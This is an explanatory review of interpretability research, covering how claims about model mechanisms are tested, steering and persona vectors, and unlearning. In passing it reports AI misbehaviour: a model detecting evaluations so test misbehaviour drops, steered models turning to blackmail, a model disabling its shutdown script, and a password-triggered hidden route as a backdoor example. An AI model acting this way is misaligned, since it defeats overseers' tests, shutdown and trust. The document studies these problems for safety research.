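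**Effect claims.** Anyone can check the claim in the first row by running the experiment. Adding 1 to a at x = 0 makes y equal to 0.5, and the network fires. This eliminates b-only, and the two remaining accounts both correctly predict this outcome. Whenever researchers can run an experiment, they can add it to the tests, and every explanation that still passes will predict the same result. An effect claim therefore never needs a unique explanation within the conditions tested, but it may fail outside them. For example, adding 0.5 to a instead of 1 makes y exactly 0.25, which does not exceed the threshold, so the network does not fire.

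**Exclusion claims.** Imagine a developer who wants to switch the behaviour off, has found unit a, and believes that nothing else can produce it. Setting a to zero at x = 1 leaves y at 0.5, so the network still fires. The claim is false, and the experiment eliminates a-only. (Swapping values between inputs would also have revealed the problem. The a-only account has an interchange accuracy of 75%, because it fails when the network runs on x = 1 with the value of a from x = 0.)

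Exclusion claims are much harder to establish in a large model, because they cover every possible route to the behaviour, including routes that are inactive on all the test inputs. Suppose the network had a third unit, c, which also added half its value to y but was 1 only when the input came with a certain password. In tests without the password, c would always be 0, so setting a and b to zero would stop the network from firing, and the developer would wrongly conclude that there was no other route. Asking the model would not solve this, because its own reports cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, as Barez and colleagues point out.

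To support an exclusion claim, the developer has to rule out every explanation that includes a route the claim excludes, but doesn't have to narrow the remaining explanations to one. Two explanations might differ on whether the network averages a and b or takes the larger of the two, but if neither includes another route, both support the claim.

**Normality claims.** On ordinary inputs, a and b are always equal. Suppose a corrupted input sets a to 1 and b to 0. The network fires, because y is 0.5. Under the a-only explanation, this is normal, because a is 1. Under the b-only explanation, the network has fired without its usual cause. Monitors built from the two explanations would give the same result on every ordinary input but different results on this one.

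When a = 1 and b = 0, the "either" account predicts the output correctly, since it requires only that at least one unit be 1, but it doesn't settle whether the case is normal. To judge that, an operator needs something to compare the case with, such as a record of the network's internal values on ordinary inputs. The record would show that the case is new, whichever account is right, because on ordinary inputs the units are always 1 together.

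**Reason claims.** On the ordinary input x = 1, both units are 1 and the network fires. The network would still have fired if only a had been 0, or if only b had been 0. So neither unit alone was the reason, if a reason is something without which the result would have been different. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Their usual example is a victim hit by two bullets at once, each fatal on its own.

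A unique explanation does not help here. Even someone with the full equation can't name a single unit as the reason, because there isn't one. The accurate answer is that at least one of the two units was 1. For a claim about reasons, the user first has to ask whether there is a definite answer.

### Matching claims to levels of causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need. They use the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation, which has three rungs:

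- Association: do the values of a go together with firing?
- Intervention: does changing a change how often the network fires?
- Counterfactual: on this particular run, would the network have fired if a had been different?

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, unit a predicts firing perfectly, and raising it at x = 0 causes firing, but on an ordinary run with x = 1 the network would have fired without it. Someone who stopped at either of the lower rungs could easily have called unit a "the cause".

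Effect claims belong on the intervention rung and reason claims on the counterfactual rung. Exclusion claims have no rung of their own, and Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement from sufficiency and necessity. Components are *sufficient* to shift a behaviour if overwriting them changes it. They are *necessary* on a given input if the output would have been different without them. For example, unit a is sufficient to make the network fire but is not necessary at x = 1. To show that some components are the only mechanism, a researcher also has to rule out other pathways within a class of mechanisms defined beforehand.

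Joshi and colleagues doubt that researchers can verify most counterfactual claims about language models. For example, they ask what a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's method, the researcher uses the recorded run to infer what else determined the output, then replaces the activations and runs the model forward with those other factors held fixed.

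This may be too pessimistic. Researchers can often replay a model's run exactly, with the same input and random numbers, and change one thing, whereas a doctor can't see what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. It is harder to decide what counts as changing one thing. In a language model, later components react when earlier ones change and may compensate for the change, so the result can depend on whether the researcher lets them react or freezes them at their recorded values. This problem doesn't arise in the tiny network, because b does not depend on a.

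The paper also suggests that different tasks need different amounts of identification. Knowing the model's internal variables up to any reversible linear mixing should be enough to sort inputs into two classes, because a new linear classifier can undo the mixing. Steering might require knowing only which group of dimensions jointly carries a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge would require knowing the individual dimensions. This is close to the rule that q(E) must be constant, since differences between explanations are acceptable if they do not affect the task. These are proposals, and the paper lists the minimum that steering and editing need in practice as an open question.

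### Usefulness as the standard

Many researchers would rather judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which announced that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now tracks its progress with *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future models.

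Experience with other measures led them to this view. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They found ways to reduce the error in reconstructing the original activations, but could not tell how useful a given reduction was. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on these components to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not.

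Nanda and his colleagues' main example of success is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers derived a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little about what was happening inside the model, but Nanda and his colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough.

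Subtracting this vector changes how the model behaves in tests, and that was enough for an effect claim. But the auditors also wanted to know how the model would behave if it believed a situation was real, and for that, the choice of vector mattered. According to the same post, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, whereas steering it towards believing it was in real use had made blackmail more common. All these vectors pass the obvious test but lead to different conclusions about the model, which is the situation the third step of the procedure is meant to detect.

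The team also studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. From the model's written reasoning, they concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The experiment firmly establishes the effect claim that the added instruction changes the model's behaviour. It gives weaker support to the reason claim that confusion led the model to disable the script, because a model that was trying to keep running and gave way only to unambiguous orders might also have complied.

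On the tiny network, the pragmatic approach works well for effect claims and quickly corrects a false exclusion claim. A team whose proxy task is to stop the network from firing will find out that a is not the only route as soon as they set it to zero. Normality claims are harder because monitors on a and b will both score perfectly on a proxy task that uses only ordinary inputs, however many it includes. The task has to include a case in which the two units differ.

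Google DeepMind warns about this kind of failure. A lie detector that only catches open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from what they care about. Joshi and colleagues state the requirement more precisely: success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The two positions are closer than they appear, because a good pragmatist who looks for flaws in her own proxy task is also looking for rival explanations, though only for those that would change the decision.

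### Understanding that should generalise

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that researchers should pursue the older and larger goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again. Such a fix can stop working at any time, without warning. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to have one that keeps working on future models, or at least to get some warning before it fails.

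Suppose, for example, that retraining raises the tiny network's threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. The network still fires at x = 1 and not at x = 0, so ordinary testing would not detect the change. But adding 1 to a at x = 0 gives y = 0.5, which is no longer enough to make the network fire. A developer who knew only that the intervention used to work would have no warning of this, but one who knew the equation would know that the intervention works only while the threshold is below 0.5, and would check the threshold after retraining.

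However, this developer benefits from knowing in more detail which quantities the result depends on, not from having eliminated the rival accounts. The experiments on the original network ruled out two of the three accounts, leaving only "either", which gives the wrong prediction after retraining because it does not mention the threshold. So an explanation that is unique at one level of detail can still fail to generalise.

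Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In the tiny network, this standard correctly rejects a-only and b-only, because neither unit is necessary, and accepts the pair. Gao also argues that real circuits are getting closer to the standard. The circuit published in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the multilayer perceptrons. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They tested their circuits by replacing everything else with its average over all the training text, which is stricter than averaging over prompts for one task.

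The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits instead of explaining an existing model. Gao also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures yet devised. A critic who replied to the post doubted that the goal is attainable, because answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The critic added that self-repair, such as backup heads perform, makes even approximate answers difficult. Both objections apply mainly to exclusion claims, because effect claims do not depend on what the rest of the model might do in other circumstances.

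The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) also defend deeper understanding. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, they argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test every input it might receive. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, which may classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability testing did not predict this mistake. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and knowing this makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

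This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal problems that testing misses, but it isn't evidence that safety needs a unique explanation. To predict the mistake, the researchers only had to know that written words can activate the same neurons as pictures. Many different accounts of the rest of CLIP would have led to the same warning.

Kästner and Crook's main example shows how to deal with a rival explanation that does matter. Researchers had found neurons in an image classifier that appeared to detect curves. But the neurons might have recognised only a limited set of curved objects, in which case they might not respond to an unfamiliar curve. The researchers ruled this out by testing the neurons on artificial images. The neurons responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow their proposed algorithm,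 and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. It is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the responses. But a network with different internal steps might have produced similar responses, so the artificial images did more to eliminate a particular rival.

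Like the pragmatists, they accept that a fairly abstract description is sometimes adequate, and that no general standard can specify how much understanding is enough, because people want explanations for such different purposes.

People who hold the ambitious position often believe that there is a correct explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. Joshi and colleagues more cautiously hold that evidence can identify a class of explanations but not which member is true. The procedure works under either view, because even if the network contains one correct explanation, a user who cannot single it out still has to check whether the candidates agree.

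### Proof without uniqueness

Some researchers will accept many explanations of a model as long as each comes with a proof. They want to state precisely what part of a model does on a limited set of inputs, then use software to check that statement for every input in the set. If the behaviour can arise in another way on any of these inputs, the software will find an example. Two different explanations can both pass this check.

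The network is small enough to check by hand. The claim that it fires only if a is 1 is true on the inputs x = 0 and x = 1. The claim fails if the check includes every combination of 0s and 1s that the two units, a and b, could have, because the network also fires when a = 0 and b = 1. The claim that the network fires only if at least one unit is 1 holds in all four combinations, so it is proved for that set.

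This proof is an exception to the idea that exclusion claims depend on eliminating rival explanations one at a time. It checks the network itself, so it covers routes that nobody has thought of, but only for the cases in the set. If the set did not include the password, the proof would be valid even though the third unit was still there. The proof also does not settle a reason claim, because it does not show which unit was responsible.

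The approach is attractive for exclusion claims about a narrow range of inputs, but its advocates don't expect to prove that a large language model will never produce harmful text. There are too many possible inputs for any known method, even if someone could define "harmful" precisely enough.

### Doubts about mechanistic explanation

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is more sceptical and argues that researchers should not look for detailed explanations of this kind. It compares AI models to the weather. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and the essay argues that researchers should not expect to understand a model neuron by neuron either. A model with terabytes of parameters is unlikely to have an accurate description that fits in a paragraph, because if it did, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. Any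 short description will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The essay also describes a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The components they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. The essay concludes that the returns on mechanistic research have been "roughly nonexistent". It recommends *representation engineering*, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. It also notes that models often behave much as before after researchers remove entire layers.

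The tiny network supports this position. An operator could ignore a and b and watch only y. Raising y above 0.25 is the only way to make the network fire, because every route to the output passes through y. The corrupted input gives y a value of 0.5, while ordinary inputs give only 0 or 1, so the operator would notice it without knowing anything about the separate units. The operator would need to examine those units only to find out which one was responsible.

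But the network was built so that everything relevant passes through one number. When researchers find a direction for honesty or refusal in a language model, they do not know that every route to the behaviour passes through it. The essay's argument about rare cases also applies here, because a single direction is an even shorter summary than a circuit and so should miss at least as many rare cases. AI Frontiers makes a reasonable case for starting with high-level patterns when the goal is to change a model's behaviour, but it gives much less reason to think that such patterns can support an exclusion claim.

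## Steering a model's behaviour

A developer can use a steering vector to make a model more polite. The claim that this works is an effect claim, so the developer can check it by comparing answers with and without the vector. Finding out what else the vector changes is harder, and two vectors that increase politeness equally may differ in their other effects.

### Building and testing a steering vector

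The usual procedure, with the tests that a careful developer would add, has seven steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts, one that draws out the behaviour and one that draws out its opposite.
2. Run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for the second set from the average for the first. The difference is the steering vector v.
3. Choose the layer at which to add it.
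4. Choose the strength α. The model then continues with h + αv in place of its activations h.
5. Compare the target behaviour with and without the vector, on new prompts.
6. Measure other behaviours that matter, such as refusal of harmful requests.
7. Repeat both measurements on prompts unlike those that produced the vector.

Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets have in common, so the prompts in a pair should differ only in the behaviour. Suppose the activations are two numbers, which average (3, 7) on polite prompts and (1, 7) on rude ones. The vector is then (2, 0). If the polite prompts are also longer, and the second number grows with length, the polite average might be (3, 9) and the vector (2, 2). Adding that vector may change the length of the answers as well as their politeness. Using more pairs evens out accidental differences, but not a difference that every pair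 shares.

The best way to choose a layer is to try several. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added vectors at different layers of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, and had a second AI model try to tell which texts came from the steered model. They chose layer 16, near the middle of the range where the second model did better than chance. Many researchers use the middle layer by convention, which is riskier because at some layers the model is so sensitive to disturbance that steering has almost no intended effect (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, 2026).

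In *AxBench*, a comparison of many methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that answers followed the user's instructions less and less well as steering strength increased. At earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the target concept less noticeable. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half, so that a strength that did well by chance would not inflate the final score. Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, then used only strengths in that range.

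Of the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues tried to steer, between 15 and 20 in each of three models did not move reliably in the right direction. An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises tests by Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) in which steering had the opposite effect on a significant share of prompts. The effect was also weaker when new instructions in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. A developer should therefore report the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite effect, as well as the average.

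### Many vectors can steer the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. Let o be the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token. For a small push, the scores change roughly in proportion:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, adding n changes none of the scores. Such vectors make up the *null space* of J. Since J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, the vectors v and v + n have the same effect. The same is true for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly available models, cites this as a proven limit on steering.

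Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They built vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and added to each one a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They compared trait scores using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2 and therefore negligible by convention.

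In another test, they compared the usual vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite, but their trait scores differed by only d = 0.19.

Many vectors can probably steer the same behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The proof holds only to first order, and a larger push adds higher-order terms that may depend on n even if Jn = 0. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so n would have to lie in the null space for every prompt, and such a vector may not exist. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for one in the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 8 and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected.

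Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that they varied appreciably in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They did not measure the null space of J, and pushing activations along a direction in which they never vary on their own may still have a large effect. Also, if each prompt supplied a single set of activations, 200 prompts could reveal at most 200 dimensions of variation.

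The perturbation test has three gaps:

- **No unsteered baseline.** The effect sizes compare one steered text with another. If v itself shifted a trait by a d of only 0.15, a difference of 0.12 would be most of its effect.
- **No relative size.** The paper does not give the length of v in this test. If it was 20, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turned it by less than 3 degrees, and nobody would expect much to change.
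- **No test of equivalence.** To show that two vectors are equivalent, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval is smaller. With 100 prompts per vector, treated as independent samples, a single estimate of d has a margin of error of about 0.28, which is more than the threshold of 0.2.

A separate test in the same paper addresses the question of size by using a random vector as long as v. Adding it moved the next-token scores 54–105% as far as steering had. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further than adding one did. But if two vectors are equally long and at right angles, replacing one with the other moves the activations √2 times as far as adding one to the other. In a model equally sensitive in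 every direction, adding the random vector would therefore move the scores about 0.71 times as far as replacing v with it. For Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

The near-opposite pair also has simpler explanations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could have returned the reversed vector, which would have given a cosine similarity of +0.54. And if neither vector changed sentiment much, their scores would have been similar anyway.

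Other experiments give better support. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors built in different ways act through functionally similar circuits, which need only about 10% of the model's edges. Ong and colleagues found that steering with random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding a random direction to a working vector should therefore usually have little effect on behaviour, even if it changes the next-token scores.

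### Equal effects on the target, unequal effects elsewhere

Suppose a model's activations are two numbers that both start at 0. The first sets how polite the answer is. The second sets how readily the model complies, and the model answers a harmful request if this number exceeds 4.

| Vector added | Politeness | Willingness to comply | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | refuses |
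| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | refuses |
| (1, 5) | 1 | 5 | answers |

The two vectors have the same effect on politeness, so measuring politeness alone would not distinguish them. But only one of them changes the second number, by 5, so only that one affects anything that depends on that number.

The vectors differ by (0, 5), which is in the null space for politeness but not for the model as a whole. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof concerns differences that affect no output. Vectors that differ only in that way also have the same side effects, at least to first order, so a developer has no reason to prefer one of them. The worrying case is two vectors that have the same effect on the target trait but different effects on other behaviour. A developer who measures only the target trait cannot tell the two cases apart.

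Controlling the target therefore requires no unique direction. Predicting side effects requires knowing which vector is used, because (1, 5) affects refusal and (1, 0) does not. Even then, the developer can add the chosen vector and measure refusal, though the result holds only for that vector at that layer and strength. If the developer tests (1, 0) and later builds a replacement from new prompts that turns out to be (1, 5), the old results don't carry over, even though both are called "the politeness vector".

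### Interventions that use dormant pathways

A vector may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden values are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and the input reaches it through h₃. Changing h₂ would also change the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input, so that pathway is *dormant*.

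The input 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second input into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the network stores x along that direction.

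Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on the "Mary and John" task. Distributed alignment search found a direction inside one multilayer perceptron that removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Without the part that the perceptron's output ignores, the direction removed 13.5%. Patching the entire perceptron did not reduce the preference. A direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference before the same check and 127.5% after it (above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name). They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers pass on at that position.

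Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, deny in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this is an illusion. They attribute it to how networks spread information over many neurons. They note that the perceptron direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. The measure of preference can also mislead, because a drop from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name halves the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three effects of this size could together change it.

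Wu and colleagues also apply the check to h₃, the obviously correct direction in the tiny network. When they remove the part that the output ignores and patch along the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the check seems to reject a correct answer. However, this result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, the output is 5. The dormant direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output number has only one direction that the output does not ignore. The tiny network therefore cannot show whether the check works. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence, and support the advice to use the residual stream.

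The dispute hardly matters for control. Makelov and colleagues themselves accept that using a dormant pathway is no fault when the aim is to change a model, for example by editing its weights. The dispute matters more when someone steers a model to learn about it, for instance to see whether it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. A developer who only wants control should still take particular care to test for side effects, since a dormant pathway puts the model into states it does not reach by itself.

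### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often get the same result as steering by asking for it in the prompt. AxBench compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. An AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

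| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to steer and detect | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741. Probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier point that activations can contain information the model does not use. Prompting worked much better in the larger model, whereas the steering methods improved little or got worse.

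Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of how the researchers chose components. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled posts from the Stack Exchange forums to find components that matched a topic, and tuned the strength for each one. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but were still lower than those of prompting. They add that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

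These tests measure whether a small model can work a topic into its answers, which is quite a different task from making it refuse harmful requests. Steering is also attractive for safety because users can find ways around prompts. Even so, a developer who proposes a steering vector should show that it does something a well-written prompt does not.

### Persona vectors

*Persona vectors* are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and their co-authors introduced them in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated process produces answers with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. Developers can subtract the vector from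 the model's activations to suppress the trait, or use it to track whether the model's character is changing.

The vectors can still work after much further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at early stages in the training of Apertus-8B, an open model, and added them to the finished version. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked, although later ones tended to be stronger. Vectors for "evil" had almost no effect if they were extracted before the model had been trained on 13 trillion tokens. A developer should therefore retest an old vector after retraining.

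In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the model's parameters. The method's inventors prefer it to subtracting the vector after fine-tuning because it does less damage to the model's abilities, but they did not check whether the model still refused harmful requests. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), nobody had studied that question directly before November 2026.

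### Finding and forecasting side effects

Refusal is worth checking even when the steering target has nothing to do with safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built from harmless data to make a model more compliant, or to make it answer in a fixed data format, substantially increased the success of attempts to bypass its safety training. These vectors made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal.

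Ong and colleagues measured side effects more broadly. They steered three models towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and had an AI judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours, using a four-point scale. They found a significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and unsteered behaviours they tested, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Much of this followed a single pattern in which steering made answers either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer. But about half of the side effects remained largely unchanged after they removed that pattern.

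These experiments did not support the common shortcut of assuming that steering leaves refusal intact if the steering vector and the refusal vector point in different directions. The similarity between the two vectors had no positive correlation with the actual effect on refusal. More generally, similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single similarity score, but steering with each can affect the other's behaviour differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

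Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They used ordinary, unsteered text to learn a matrix W that estimates how a change at the steering layer will appear a few layers later. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted side effect of v is the dot product r·(Wv), which can be positive or negative. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50–58%.

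The forecast does not predict the size of a side effect. The best predictor of size was how much the behaviour usually changes when someone steers towards something else. Because up to a third of the predicted directions were wrong, the method can help a developer decide which behaviours to test first, but it cannot replace the tests. The results do show that predicting side effects, unlike producing the target effect, benefits from knowing what later layers do with a vector. An approximate account of those layers was enough to beat the simpler methods, with no claim that it was the model's unique mechanism.

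## Checking that knowledge has been removed from a model

A steering vector changes a model only while the developer applies it, but developers sometimes want a lasting change. For example, a model may have memorised a private person's phone number, and that person wants it deleted. The surest way to remove the number is to train a new model on data that never mentions it, but this costs too much for a large model. Developers therefore usually train the existing model further until it stops giving the number, a process researchers call *unlearning*.

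Interpretability could help developers choose which parts of a model to change and verify afterwards that the knowledge is gone. Choosing well requires only an effect claim, that changing these weights will stop the model from giving the answer, and developers can test that directly. Verification requires an exclusion claim, that nothing left in the model would let anyone recover the answer.

Breaking a circuit that is sufficient to produce a fact doesn't show that the model has lost the fact. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and then breaks it. The model may well have other ways to produce the answer.

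### Choosing where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer should edit a fact where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They first added random noise to the name of the subject. In the Space Needle example, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, for example, that would recover 54% of the loss and would suggest that those layers store much of the fact.

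Next they used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one multilayer perceptron, to make the model give a new, false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers that tracing picked out. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

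That comparison is a somewhat weak test of tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, one of which was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

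Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This helps anyone who only wants to change a model's answers. But they judged every edit by the model's outputs, and an overridden fact may still be in the weights.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for what the edits left behind. They worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (two Gemma models and Llama 3) and, for their main experiments, a set of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained each model to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 of the athletes, changing only selected components, and compared several ways to select them:

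- **Effect on the output.** They chose components by causal tracing, or by a faster approximation of activation patching.
- **Fact lookup.** They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer, and chose the multilayer perceptrons in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.
- **Baselines.** They changed all components, all multilayer perceptrons, or a random selection.

When the researchers asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format not used for the edits, the fact-lookup edits beat all the others by more than 40% at producing the new answer. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits chosen by their effect on the output, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Probes could also still recover the original sport from the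 early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits chosen by their effect on the output.

The relearning result comes from only one task. On each of the others, either all the models relearned easily or none did. The 20% figure is also suspiciously low, because random guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. If 20% is the share of athletes whose sport the models got right, they did worse than chance, perhaps because they still gave the false answers they had been taught.

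Even taken at face value, these results don't show that editing needs the true mechanism. Guo and colleagues used a rough two-stage account in which some layers look up what the model knows about the athlete and later layers turn it into an answer. Many different circuits inside the lookup layers would have led to the same editing advice. The benefit came from targeting an intermediate step, the stored information, rather than the wording of the answer.

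Other work supports this reading. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, trained a Llama model on exam questions in seven languages, then tried to remove school chemistry using text in only three of them. They changed one layer at a time:

| Layer changed | Chemistry accuracy | History and law accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 59% |
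| 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 9 | 1% | 55% |
| 30 | 74% | 59% |

They had chosen layer 9 by measuring how similarly each layer represents the same text in different languages, which is a very coarse description of what a layer does. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, specified what the activations should become instead of where to intervene. To make a model forget Stephen King, they trained it until his name produced activations resembling those for an invented person. This substantially reduced correct answers about the targeted people and did little damage to other knowledge.

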